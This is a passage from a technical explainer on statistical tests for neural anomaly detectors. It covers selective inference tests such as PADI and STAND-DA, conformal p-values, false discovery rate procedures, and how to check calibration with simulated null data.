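### What it costs to fix the signs

PADI's power depends heavily on the condition that no feature's difference changes sign. With independent noise of equal size, moving along the line by 1 changes the absolute difference of each of the D features by 1/D. As z falls, all the differences shrink together until the smallest reaches zero. The sign condition therefore requires

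z ≥ z_obs − D × (smallest absolute difference).

Suppose an input with five features differs from the reference average by 10, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 noise standard deviations. The statistic is 12.2, but z can fall only by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, to 11.7, before a sign changes. If there are many references and the detector would flag every input from that point upwards, the p-value is

P(Z ≥ 12.2/√5)/P(Z ≥ 11.7/√5) ≈ 0.29.

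The result is not significant, even though one feature is ten standard deviations from normal. If all five features differed by 2.44, the statistic would still be 12.2, but the p-value would be about 5 × 10⁻⁸.

A test with this condition therefore readily detects anomalies that change every feature but often misses those that change only a few. In their power simulations, Thanh and colleagues used only five features and added the same amount to all of them, which is the favourable case. They checked the error rate with up to 80 features. For a 900-pixel patch with independent noise, a defect that darkens 45 pixels by 3 standard deviations would be detected only about 8% of the time, barely more often than if there were no defect. This figure does not apply directly to real images, where noise is correlated and pixels therefore move by different amounts along the line.

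Comparing PADI with its single-piece version cannot reveal the problem, because both fix the signs. A more informative comparison would use a statistic that does not need the signs, such as the pixel distance in the NeurIPS version of the nearest-neighbour test. An analyst who expects small, local defects should measure PADI's power on simulations of such defects before relying on it.

The size of the reference set matters much less. Thanh and colleagues found similar power with 5, 10, 15 and 20 normal references. The variance of each difference is proportional to 1 + 1/m, where m is the number of references, so going from 5 to 20 references reduces the standard deviation by only about 6%. The references must also be independent of the data used to estimate the noise, as discussed in the section on calibration.

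PADI runs on a graphics processor (GPU), using custom code that computes each layer's output and its limits on z at the same time. On a Tesla P100, a GPU from 2016, finding 𝒵 took about 9 seconds for a network with four convolutional blocks and 46 seconds for one with seven. The other calculations took less than 0.3 seconds. At about 9 seconds per p-value, testing five flagged patches in a photograph would take roughly 45 seconds, which is acceptable for a doubtful case but slow for a production line.

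### Records from a hospital with little data

The GPU code builds on an earlier test for cases where normal data are scarce. In *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation* (2025; published in *Statistics and Computing* in 2026), Tran, Nguyen and Vo consider a hospital with few patient records that uses information from a hospital with many. Domain adaptation trains a network to extract features whose distribution is as similar as possible in the two hospitals. An autoencoder then reconstructs these features, and the method flags the 5% of records with the highest reconstruction errors.

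The test, called STAND-DA, compares each flagged record with the average of the unflagged records from the same hospital. It needs no separate reference set, but the average includes any anomalies the detector missed. The statistic is again a sum of absolute differences with fixed signs, so a patient with only one very abnormal measurement may get a large p-value.

The selection event is more complicated when records are ranked than when the threshold is fixed, because whether one patient's record is flagged depends on the reconstruction errors of all the others. Tran and colleagues measure reconstruction error by absolute differences, so comparing two records gives linear inequalities once the signs of the errors are fixed. The search covers all the sign patterns along the line, so fixing the signs does not reduce the test's power. The original GPU code supports only fully connected layers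 and ReLUs, and PADI added support for convolutions, batch normalization and max pooling.

In an example based on heart disease, the detector flagged two healthy patients, and the selective test gave both of them large p-values. Tran and colleagues then repeated the experiment:

| Repetitions | Flagging without a test | Naive test | STAND-DA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.050 |
| 240 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.052 |

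The false positive rate without a test is 1.0 because the calculation includes only healthy patients whom the detector had already flagged. The naive rate rises from 0.45 to 0.70 between the two rows. Repeating the experiment more often should only make the estimate more precise, and the gap is too large to be chance, so something else probably differed between the rows. The corrected rates are close to 5% in both.

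Flagging a fixed 5% of patients also limits how many anomalies the method can find. If 10% of the patients are ill, the detector misses at least half of those who are ill before the test begins. If every patient is healthy, the detector still flags 5% of them, and the test has to screen out those false alarms.

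## Conformal p-values and testing many inputs at once

The selective tests in the previous sections need a model of the noise and many runs of the network on altered inputs. A conformal p-value needs neither. It ranks a new input's anomaly score among the scores of n normal examples that played no part in training the detector:

p = (1 + number of held-out normal scores at least as large as the new score)/(n + 1).

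If 3 of 99 held-out examples score at least as high as the new input, the p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. If none do, it is 0.01, the smallest value possible with 99 examples. The detector can have any architecture, since the formula uses only its final scores.

### Why ranking is enough

The null hypothesis is that the new input is exchangeable with the held-out examples. The detector applies the same fixed function to all n + 1 inputs, so under the null hypothesis their scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from highest to lowest, each with probability 1/(n + 1). The p-value is at most k/(n + 1) exactly when the new score is among the k highest, so

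P(p ≤ k/(n + 1)) = k/(n + 1).

This holds whatever the distribution of the data. The error rate therefore equals the level at every multiple of 1/(n + 1). At levels in between, it equals the next lower multiple, as the bounds in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) confirm. With 99 held-out examples, exactly 5% of normal inputs get a p-value of 0.05 or less. With 50 examples, only the top two of 51 ranks qualify, so the rate is 3.9%. Ties can only raise the p-value, which keeps the test valid. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new input. Without it, one in n + 1 normal inputs would get a p-value of 0.

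The held-out examples must be separate from the training data, because training lowers the scores of the examples it uses. Thanh and colleagues set their threshold from training scores. If they instead flagged inputs with a conformal p-value of 0.05 or less, their detector would flag at most 5% of normal inputs on average.

How the held-out data was collected also matters. Whole EEG recordings from different people may be exchangeable, but a short window from a new patient is not exchangeable with hundreds of windows from a single earlier patient.

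Even with suitable data, the guarantee is an average over all normal inputs. Suppose 10% of a hospital's healthy patients are elderly, and ordinary ageing raises their anomaly scores. The overall error rate could then be 5% with a rate of 1% among younger patients and 41% among elderly ones. Ranking elderly patients only against elderly held-out examples would fix this, if there are enough of them. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) notes that earlier conformal tests for outliers mostly offered only the average guarantee, and develops p-values that test whether an input is unusual given its other characteristics.

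### One hundred patches at once

An inspector who cuts a photograph of a flawless product into 100 patches and tests each at the 0.05 level should expect five false flags. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Tests that share a held-out set are not quite independent, because if the scores in that set happen to be low, all the p-values will be too small. With 99 held-out examples and otherwise independent patches, the chance of at least one false flag is still 97.1%.

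The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and declares the k inputs with the smallest p-values significant. Suppose four of ten inputs have p-values of 0.001, 0.011, 0.012 and 0.030, and the other six have p-values above 0.2. At α = 0.05, the first four thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020. The third p-value is below its threshold and no later one is, so the procedure declares the first three inputs significant, even though the second p-value exceeds its own threshold.

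*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies how sharing a held-out set affects such procedures. The p-values of any two normal inputs have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), which is only about 0.01 with 99 held-out examples. The paper proves that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates this form of positive dependence, so the false discovery rate stays at or below α times the share of normal inputs in the batch. If every input is normal, any outlier declared is a false discovery, so the chance of declaring at least one is at most α.

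Other procedures are less robust. Fisher's combination test adds up the logarithms of the p-values to check whether a batch contains any anomaly. With three times as many test inputs as held-out examples, the small correlations between the p-values roughly quadruple the variance of this sum. Bates and colleagues show that the error rate of a nominal 5% test then approaches 20.5% in large samples.

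The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has a different problem, which is that conformal p-values cannot be arbitrarily small. To declare k inputs, it needs a threshold αk/m of at least 1/(n + 1), so k must be at least

m/(α(n + 1)).

With 100 patches, 99 held-out examples and α = 0.05, the procedure declares at least 20 patches anomalous or none. Twenty patches at the minimum p-value of 0.01 are enough. If fewer than 20 have that p-value, more patches must have small p-values, such as 40 at or below 0.02. A product with one scratched patch would pass inspection unless many other patches also had small p-values.

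The proof also assumes that the normal test inputs are independent of one another. Patches from the same photograph may not be, because they share its lighting, and overlapping patches share pixels. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure allows any dependence but divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 5.19 for 100 patches. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) recommends it for overlapping windows of data, where nobody has established the positive dependence. The table shows the fewest patches out of 100 that each procedure can declare anomalous at a false discovery rate of 5%.

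| Held-out examples | Smallest p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 20 | Cannot declare any |
| 499 | 0.002 | 4 | 21 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 2 | 11 |
| 1,999 | 0.0005 | 1 | 6 |
| 10,374 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

### Finding rare anomalies

Controlling the false discovery rate can mean missing many anomalies. In the previous section's example, 100 of 10,000 inputs were anomalies, and only 16% of the detector's alarms were real. With a very large held-out set, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% would flag about 28 inputs, of which 26 or 27 would be real, and miss nearly three-quarters of the anomalies. Its p-value threshold would be about 0.00014, and conformal p-values can be that small only with more than 7,000 held-out examples.

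*Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) examines these limits with simulations and exact calculations. With 1,000 held-out examples, 1,000 test inputs and a target of 10%, the procedure must declare at least ten inputs anomalous or none. A perfect detector, which always scores anomalies above normal inputs, finds all the anomalies if there are ten, but its power is only 3.1% if there are five. Increasing the held-out examples to 1,100 lowers that power to 2.4%, because normal inputs are less likely to reach the minimum p-value and bring the total to ten. With 1,999, the procedure can declare as few as five inputs, and the power rises to 100%.

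AUROC, the usual measure of a detector's quality, can be misleading here. It is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two detectors with the same AUROC of 0.9, using 1,000 held-out examples and batches in which 5% of inputs were anomalies. One had a power of 0.02% and the other 49.5%. Only scores that normal inputs almost never reach can remain significant after the correction, and only the second detector gave many anomalies such scores.

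The decision about one input also depends on the rest of the batch. In another simulation, the procedure flagged the same anomaly 74.5% of the time in a batch of 25 but 44.7% of the time in a batch of 250, although the anomaly's p-value had not changed. Replacing nine normal inputs in the larger batch with anomalies raised the rate to 69.9%. A patient's result could therefore depend on who else had a scan that day, so the hospital should decide how to group scans into batches before seeing any scores.

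### A guarantee for one held-out set

A hospital usually has a single held-out set and uses it for every patient, while the 5% guarantee is an average over all the sets it might have collected. For a given set of 99 examples, the share of normal inputs with p-values of at most 0.05 is

P(p ≤ 0.05 given the held-out set) ~ Beta(5, 95).

This distribution has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. About one held-out set in ten gives an error rate above 8%, and testing more patients against the same set does not bring that rate closer to 5%. With 999 held-out examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

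Bates and colleagues therefore increase each p-value by an amount that depends on the number of held-out examples, n, and a chosen tolerance, δ. With δ = 0.1, the adjusted p-values are valid at all levels simultaneously for at least 90% of held-out sets. With 1,000 examples, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

They tried this on seven public datasets, using an isolation forest (a detector built from random decision trees) and a target false discovery rate of 20%. On credit card fraud, without the adjustment, the false discovery rate averaged 19.1%, but its 90th percentile across training and held-out sets was 22.8%. The adjustment lowered the 90th percentile to 20.2% and the power from 67.9% to 61.1%. On handwritten digits, it lowered the power from 41.7% to 9.6%.

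In one of Hennhöfer and Preisach's simulations, the unadjusted procedure exceeded its 10% target for 31% of held-out sets of 1,000 examples. One version of the adjustment cut that share to at most 2% but also cut average power from 55.7% to 0.1%. With 5,000 examples, power fell only from 60.8% to 48.1%. The adjustment is therefore practical only with a large held-out set, unless the anomalies are very easy to detect.

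The same concern arises for language models. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) tests for hallucinations, meaning fluent but false output, using several scores of the same output. It computes a conformal p-value for each score from held-out prompts that did not lead to hallucinations, then compares the p-values with ranked thresholds. If the held-out set is large enough, the false alarm rate when using that set stays at or below α with probability 1 − δ. The tests use different scores for one output, so the correction limits false alarms per output, not the false discovery rate across outputs.

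### Learning the score from the batch

A detector trained only on normal data has no information about what the anomalies in a particular batch look like. AdaDetect, from Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, learns from the test inputs too. One of their examples has normal images of the handwritten digit 4 and a test batch that mixes 4s with 9s. The method has four steps:

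1. Split the normal images into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Mix the held-out part with the test batch, and train a classifier to tell the training part from this mixture.
3. Score each held-out and test image by the classifier's estimate of the probability that it belongs to the mixture.
4. Compute conformal p-values from these scores and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

Only the mixture contains 9s, so a good classifier gives them high scores. The p-values remain valid because the classifier gets no information about which images in the mixture are held out and which are under test. If reordering the mixture does not change the scoring function, the normal test images and the held-out images have exchangeable scores, even though both helped train the classifier.

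Marandon and colleagues prove that this method controls the false discovery rate with any classifier that meets this condition. A poor classifier only reduces the test's power. However, each new batch requires training a new classifier, so both an input's score and its final result depend on the rest of the batch. The method suits a large batch with many similar anomalies better than a single scan.

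### Contaminated and outdated held-out data

People seldom check every example in a large held-out set, so it may contain some anomalies. These usually make the test conservative. Suppose 50 of 999 held-out examples are anomalies that all score higher than the normal ones. A p-value of 0.01 allows at most nine held-out scores to be as high as the new one, so a new anomaly has to outscore at least 41 of the 50. If the held-out anomalies had unusually low scores instead, the p-values would be too small, but this is unlikely with a reasonable detector.

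Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured the effect on images. Normal images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and anomalies came from six other collections. The detector used features from a pretrained ResNet18. The table gives averages over the six collections and 100 random splits, with 5% contamination and a significance level of 0.01.

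| Held-out set | Type I error rate | Power relative to the contaminated set |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated and left as it is | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| All anomalies removed | 0.9% | 1.96 |
| Highest 5% of scores removed | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| 50 random examples, keeping those a person labels normal | 0% | 0 |
| Anomalies removed after a person labels the 50 highest scores | 0.8% | 1.79 |

Automatically deleting the highest scores is invalid because it also deletes the normal examples that show how high normal scores can go. A small clean set has no power at this level because its smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Having a person label the 50 highest-scoring examples in the larger set gives most of the benefit of a fully clean set and keeps the smallest possible p-value low.

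A change in the normal inputs themselves is more dangerous, because it can make p-values too small. If a hospital starts seeing older patients, for example, it can weight each held-out example by w, the number of times more common that kind of patient has become. The weighted p-value is

p = (w_test + sum of w over held-out examples scoring at least as high)/(w_test + sum of w over all held-out examples).

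If 99 held-out examples have an average weight of 1 and the new patient has a weight of 5, the smallest possible p-value is 5/104, or 0.048, instead of 0.01 without weights. This makes the types of patients that have become more common the hardest to flag. Weighting cannot help if the held-out set has no examples of the new kind, as may happen with images from a new scanner.

Hennhöfer and Preisach point out that weighted p-values may lack the positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs. They describe an alternative by Jin and Candès that controls the false discovery rate when the weights are exactly right. If the hospital estimates the weights from separate data, and those weights may be up to 1.5 times too large or too small, the guaranteed limit on the false discovery rate rises from 5% to about 11%.

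*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) covers cases where the mix of subgroups changes in an unknown way. To detect hallucinations, it uses held-out answers that are all hallucinated. Its threshold is therefore meant to guarantee recall, the share of hallucinations detected, rather than to limit false alarms.

### Testing only the flagged inputs

A conformal p-value is valid for a normal input chosen without regard to its score. Suppose a detector flags every input with a conformal p-value of at most 0.05, and the analyst then uses the same p-values to test only the flagged inputs at the 0.05 level. The test rejects all of them, so its error rate among flagged normal inputs is 100%. If the detector used a higher cutoff that flagged 20% of normal inputs, the rate would be 0.05/0.20, or 25%.

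The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does not fix this if the analyst applies it only to the flagged inputs. Out of 10,000 normal inputs, the detector flags about 500, all with p-values of at most 0.05. The procedure's threshold for the largest of these 500 p-values is also 0.05, so it wrongly declares all 500 inputs anomalous. If the analyst applied the procedure to all 10,000 p-values, the chance of declaring even one input anomalous would be at most 5%. The simplest correction is therefore to include the unflagged inputs.

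When the analyst wants a guarantee for the flagged inputs alone, the held-out examples have to go through the same selection. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Multiple Testing after Data-dependent Selection*, rank each selected input only among the held-out nulls that pass the same selection rule:

p = (1 + number of flagged held-out normal examples scoring at least as high)/(1 + number of flagged held-out normal examples).

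In the threshold example from the section on conditioning, the program tested scores above 1.5 and one scan scored 2.0. Of 10,000 held-out normal scans, about 668 would score above 1.5 and 228 above 2.0. The conformal p-value would then be 229/669, or about 0.34, nearly the same as the selective p-value from the bell curve. The conformal version estimates the truncated distribution from data instead of calculating it from a noise model.

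Computing p-values from only the flagged held-out examples requires a large held-out set. If the detector flags 5% of normal inputs, a held-out set of 99 contains about five flagged examples, so the smallest possible p-value is about 1/6. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 flagged examples, or about 380 held-out examples in total.

For selection rules that use a fixed threshold or pick the K highest-ranked inputs, Wang and colleagues prove that these p-values are valid given the selection and that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. Their printed algorithm compares the p-values with αk/m, where m is the total number of test inputs, but their proof uses the number of selected inputs instead of m. Both versions control the false discovery rate, but the printed one is stricter than necessary. Its thresholds are 20 times lower when the detector selects 5% of inputs.

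More complicated selection rules need a more careful choice of comparison examples, because whether one input is selected can depend on all the others. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, put each held-out example in the place of the test input and keep it only if the same selection would have occurred. They use the remaining examples to build prediction sets, which are ranges of plausible outcomes. The argument is again that these examples are exchangeable with the test input given the selection. The method works for any selection rule that does not depend on the order of the held-out examples. They cite a drug-discovery dataset in which more than 30% of the seemingly promising prediction sets missed the true outcome, although the nominal error rate was 1%. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* aims for the same kind of guarantee when inputs arrive one at a time, by choosing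 suitable comparison examples from past data.

### Choosing between conformal and selective tests

An ordinary conformal test at the 0.05 level limits false alarms to 5% of all normal inputs, while a selective test limits them to 5% of the flagged inputs for which its null hypothesis is true. Conformal p-values are usually the better choice for screening whole inputs when many normal examples from the same source are available. They allow for natural variation between healthy people without assuming that it is Gaussian, work with large transformers, and require only one run of the network per new input.

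A selective test is preferable when there are too few held-out examples for a conformal test to reach small p-values, provided the Gaussian noise model is credible and the analyst can estimate the covariance well. A conformal test would need about 20 million held-out examples to produce a p-value as small as the selective p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸ in the previous section.

The selective test is also the natural choice for a region within a single image. Conformal ranking requires comparable regions from other images, but the network marks a region of a different shape and position in each one. Other pixels in the same image cannot replace them because different tissues are not exchangeable. If the images are aligned and the analyst chooses a patch before seeing the new image, a conformal test can compare that patch with the same patch in held-out images, but it no longer tests the region that the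 network marked.

The analyst could instead let the network mark a region in every held-out image, compute the contrast between the inside and outside of each region, and rank the new image's contrast among them. This corrects for selection because every image goes through the same steps. But the null hypothesis is that the whole image comes from the normal source. A rejection means the image is unusual, and the unusual contrast could come from the region or from the tissue outside it.

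## Checking that the p-values are calibrated

A proof that a p-value is calibrated depends on assumptions, several of which concern quantities nobody can observe, such as the true brightness of a pixel. But an analyst can check calibration by simulating inputs for which the null hypothesis is true and counting how often the test rejects it.

### What has to hold

| Requirement of a selective test | Effect of a failure | How the failure shows |
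|---|---|---|
| The simulated inputs satisfy the null hypothesis that the test states | Correct rejections count as errors | The rejection rate rises when the simulated noise gets weaker |
| The model, threshold, noise estimate and reference data do not depend on the tested input | P-values are usually too small | Inputs used for training or tuning give different rates from new ones |
| The covariance of the noise is correct | P-values are too small if the noise is understated, too large if it is overstated | Rates are wrong at every level, and often more so for some region shapes |
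| The noise has the assumed shape | P-values are too small if the tails are heavier than assumed | The relative error is largest at the strictest levels |
| The test conditions on every selection step | P-values are too small | Rates are too high, but only if the simulation repeats the missing step |
| The truncation region is accurate | P-values can be wrong in either direction | P-values change when the search becomes finer |

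A network trained on a scan may mark a region because it has memorized that scan's noise, and conditioning on the region does not correct for this. To measure the effect, an analyst can generate 2,000 noise images, train the network on half of them and run the test on all of them. The null hypothesis is true for both halves, so a clear difference between their rejection rates must come from the training.

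In their Deep SVDD test, Thanh and colleagues also keep the normal reference examples separate from the data used to estimate the covariance. If the noise is skewed, a covariance estimated from the references generally depends on their average. This doesn't happen with exactly Gaussian noise, because the average and sample covariance of Gaussian data are independent. Separate data can also make the estimate more precise, since a test may have only 5 to 20 references. A standard deviation estimated from 20 examples is typically off by about 16%, compared with 2% for 1,000 examples.

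Errors in the noise model matter more after selection, because the p-value then depends only on the tail of the bell curve. The next table uses the earlier example, where the analyst tests only values above 1.5. It shows the share of tested noise values that the test rejects when the real noise differs from the assumed noise. The skewed noise is the sum of a normal and an exponential value, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

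| Level of the test | Noise as assumed | Standard deviation 10% larger | Skewed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 14% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 7.9% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 2.1% | 4.1% |

If the analyst tested every value, the same two errors would raise the 5% rate only to 6.7% and 5.4%. Noise may therefore be close enough to Gaussian for an ordinary test but not for a selective one.

### Choices that nobody recorded

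A missing selection step is the hardest failure to find, because a simulation that also omits it will give uniform p-values. Suppose an analyst draws attention regions at thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and reports the smallest of the three p-values. Each p-value is calibrated by itself, and a simulation with the threshold fixed at 0.6 would confirm this. But if the three were independent, the smallest would be at or below 0.05 in 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of null cases. For the smallest of eight independent p-values, one per layer, it would be 33.7%. Choosing an attention head, a trained network or a way of smoothing the image after looking at the results has the same effect.

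If the analyst wrote down a few options beforehand, a Bonferroni correction for the number of options makes the smallest p-value valid again, though only on average over the options. If nobody recorded what was tried, no calculation can make the p-value valid, and the analyst has to choose every setting before testing new data.

Researchers also choose which datasets to show. Katsuoka and colleagues evaluated their diffusion test on only four of the 15 MVTec AD categories, and the nearest-neighbour and Deep SVDD tests were also evaluated on only some of them. Good error rates on those four categories do not show how the diffusion test would perform on the rest.

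### Simulating true nulls

The simulation should send artificial inputs through the same steps as real ones:

1. Choose a true image for which the null hypothesis holds.
2. Add noise with the covariance and shape of the real noise, at the stage where noise enters real data.
3. Run all the preprocessing, the network and the rule that selects a region or flags the input.
4. If the input would be tested in practice, compute its p-value.
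5. Repeat with new noise, and keep every p-value.

The simulation should include preprocessing because it can change the noise. In one experiment, Katsuoka and colleagues shrink slices of brain scans from 240 by 240 pixels to 64 by 64 and standardize each scan using its own mean and variance. Shrinking an image can blend neighbouring pixels and correlate their noise. Dividing by the scan's own standard deviation makes the scaling factor depend on the tested data, so that factor would change along the line X(z) = a + bz.

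The attention, VAE, diffusion and saliency papers all simulate nulls with a true brightness of zero everywhere. This makes the averages equal for any region, but flat images look nothing like a brain, and a network may behave differently on them. The more general hypothesis η·s = c of Miwa and colleagues allows realistic images. The analyst takes a smoothed scan as the true image s, adds noise, and uses the network to mark a region. Because s is known, so is the true contrast η·s, and the analyst can set c equal to it. The null hypothesis is then true by construction, so the p-values should be uniform even though the image has structure.

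For an anomaly detector, the error rate should count only the inputs that the detector flags. If it flags 5% of normal inputs, getting 1,000 p-values takes about 20,000 simulated inputs. Dividing the number of rejections by all 20,000 could make a badly miscalibrated test look safe, because a test that rejected 60% of flagged normal inputs would appear to have an error rate of only 3%.

### How many nulls are enough

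If a test is calibrated, the number of rejections among N independent nulls follows a binomial distribution. The observed rate then has a standard error of

√(α(1 − α)/N).

About 95% of the time, the observed rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of α.

| Level | Rates compatible with calibration, 1,000 nulls | Rates compatible with calibration, 10,000 nulls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4% to 1.6% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
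| 0.05 | 3.7% to 6.3% | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| 0.10 | 8.2% to 11.8% | 9.4% to 10.6% |

A rate inside the range does not prove calibration, because a slightly miscalibrated test often lands there too. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate r from α, the simulation needs about

N = [(1.96√(α(1 − α)) + 0.84√(r(1 − r)))/(r − α)]²

nulls. For α = 0.05, this gives:

| True error rate | Nulls needed |
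|---|---|
| 10% | 185 |
| 7% | 1,030 |
| 6% | 3,900 |
| 5.5% | 15,300 |

A thousand simulated nulls are enough to detect a false positive rate of 7%, but distinguishing 5.5% from 5% takes about 15,000. An error rate of 5.5% would be harmless for most uses, so the larger simulation is worthwhile mainly because a small excess at the 0.05 level can indicate a much larger relative excess at stricter significance levels.

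Running time limits how many null p-values can be computed in practice. The Deep SVDD test took 9 seconds per p-value with its smaller network on an old GPU, so 1,000 null p-values would take two and a half hours and 10,000 would take 25 hours. With the larger network, which took 46 seconds per p-value, 10,000 would take more than five days.

Simulation cannot check the smallest published p-values. In their saliency paper, Miwa and colleagues report a selective p-value of 2.66 × 10⁻²⁰ for a scan with a tumour. Even a billion simulations under the null would almost certainly produce no p-value that small, so the figure depends entirely on the Gaussian formula. Reading it as "very small" is safer than treating it as an exact probability.

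### Reading the results

Rejection rates at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 are the most direct evidence, because they measure the errors a user would make. A quantile plot, like those published for the si4onnx package, shows the whole distribution. The analyst sorts the p-values and plots them against evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. Uniform p-values lie close to the diagonal. If the observed p-values are on the vertical axis, points below the diagonal mean the p-values are too small. Values below 0.05 occupy only a twentieth of the axis, so logarithmic axes are better for checking the small p-values that determine significance.

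A formal test of uniformity can miss errors at small p-values, which matter most. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between u and the share of p-values at or below u. With 1,000 p-values, it rejects uniformity at the 5% level only if that gap exceeds about 0.043. If a test wrongly rejects 8% of nulls at the 0.05 level but has the correct rate at larger levels, the gap is about 0.03, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would usually miss the error. Checking the rejection rate at 0.05 would detect it about 97% of the time.

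The overall rate can also look correct when errors cancel out, such as a rate of 9% for small regions and 1% for large ones. Because the selective guarantee applies to each region separately, the p-values should be uniform among small regions, among large ones, and among those near the edge of the image. The analyst can group the p-values by any property of the region, but not by the size of the test statistic, because large statistics go with small p-values even in a perfect test.

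Each extra group or setting is another chance for a false alarm. If a calibrated test is checked in 16 independent settings, there is a 56% chance that at least one rate falls outside its 95% range. When a single rate does, it is sensible to rerun that setting with a larger set of new nulls.

### Breaking the test on purpose

The naive test is a simple control because it should reject far too often on the same simulated null data. If it does not, selection has little effect in the simulation, so a good result for the selective test is little evidence that it corrects for selection.

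Removing one condition at a time is more informative, as the two failed versions of the Deep SVDD test showed. If the error rate stays the same without a condition, the condition may be unnecessary for those inputs, or the code may never have applied it. Testing inputs for which the condition should matter can show which explanation is correct.

The truncation region 𝒵 is worth checking separately, especially for transformers, where the search relies on guessed Lipschitz constants. An analyst can draw random values of z, run the network on X(z), and check whether 𝒵 contains exactly the values that leave the detected region unchanged. If the search range is 26 units long, 1,000 random values have a 99.7% chance of hitting a missed piece 0.15 units wide. This takes 1,000 network runs per image, but a few images are enough to find most programming errors. Because the check doesn't use the search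 code, it would also expose a reversed inequality like those in several of the published formulas.

The next step is to vary the architecture and the input size. A deeper network can make 𝒵 more fragmented, and a larger image can change the typical size of the region. It is most important to check the combination the analyst plans to use, because a test that works with a large network and with large images separately may still fail when both are large.

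Only tests that pass these checks belong in a comparison of power. A test that rejects everything has 100% power, and even a small excess of type I errors makes a test look more powerful than it is. The attention, VAE, saliency and Deep SVDD papers follow this rule and leave the naive test out of their power comparisons. If a test is only slightly liberal, the analyst can lower its cutoff until it rejects 5% of simulated nulls and then measure its power.

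The power experiment should also use only information that a user would have. For industrial photographs, Katsuoka and colleagues take the overlap between the region marked by the diffusion model and the annotated defect. If the test statistic uses only that overlap, the measured power may be too high, since a user inspecting a new product has no annotation.

### Estimating the noise from the tested image

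Shiraishi and colleagues repeated their simulations with 10,000 noise images per setting, using the sample variance of the tested image instead of a noise estimate from separate data. The attention test still controlled the type I error rate.

These images were an easy case because they had the same true brightness everywhere and independent noise. All the variation between pixels was noise, so 256 pixels were enough to estimate its standard deviation to within about 4%. In an image with structure, the sample variance also includes real differences in brightness. If half the pixels of a healthy scan have a true brightness of 12, the other half 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the sample standard deviation will be about 1.41. The test would then usually be conservative.

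A real lesion can become harder to detect in the same way. If 25 of 256 pixels are brighter than the rest by 3 noise standard deviations, the sample standard deviation rises to about 1.34 times the noise standard deviation, which shrinks the test statistic by a quarter.

Correlated noise causes the opposite problem. A test that uses only the variance of single pixels treats neighbouring pixels as independent. In the attention simulations, neighbouring pixels are correlated only along rows. The simulations of Miwa and colleagues for the VAE test include noise with a correlation of 0.25 between neighbours along both rows and columns. With correlation in both directions, the average of a 5 by 5 block has about 2.2 times the variance it would have with independent noise. Both papers gave their tests the correct covariance, so their good results do not show that the tests stay calibrated with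 a wrong one.

On real scans, these errors can partly cancel. In their brain-scan experiment, Katsuoka and colleagues estimate the mean and variance of each scan from its brain pixels, leaving out the annotated tumour. The estimate counts ordinary anatomy as noise, which makes the test more conservative. If the test also treats the pixels as independent, ignoring their correlation makes it more liberal. Leaving out the tumour requires knowing where it is, which is what the detector is supposed to find.

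### Noise that is not Gaussian

The attention, VAE and diffusion papers test the same five families of non-Gaussian noise. The skew normal distribution is lopsided. The exponentially modified normal distribution, the source of the skewed noise in the table above, has a heavier tail on one side. Two more families are versions of the generalized normal distribution, one with a sharper peak and heavier tails than the bell curve, and the other with a flatter peak and lighter tails. The fifth, Student's t distribution, is symmetric with heavy tails.

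The researchers set each family at 1-Wasserstein distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 from the standard normal distribution, then rescaled the noise to have the same mean and variance. This distance is the average gap between matching quantiles of two distributions, so at 0.04 the quantiles differ by an average of 0.04 standard deviations. This is a mild departure, since uniform noise would be at a distance of about 0.15.

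| Test | Nulls per setting | Levels | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention regions | 10,000 | 0.01 and 0.05 | Conservative for the flatter noise, slightly high for three families, too high for exponentially modified noise |
| VAE anomaly regions | 1,000 | 0.05 and 0.10 | Good control for all five families |
| Diffusion anomaly regions | 1,000 | 0.05 and 0.10 | Good control for all five families |
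| Saliency regions | None | None | No results for non-Gaussian noise |

Shiraishi and colleagues say that their test still controls the error rate for the three families with slightly high rates, but strictly, a test fails to control the error rate if the rate is above the significance level. With 10,000 nulls, chance can explain a rate of up to about 5.4% at the 0.05 level. The published plots do not show exact figures, so it is hard to tell how far the rates exceed this.

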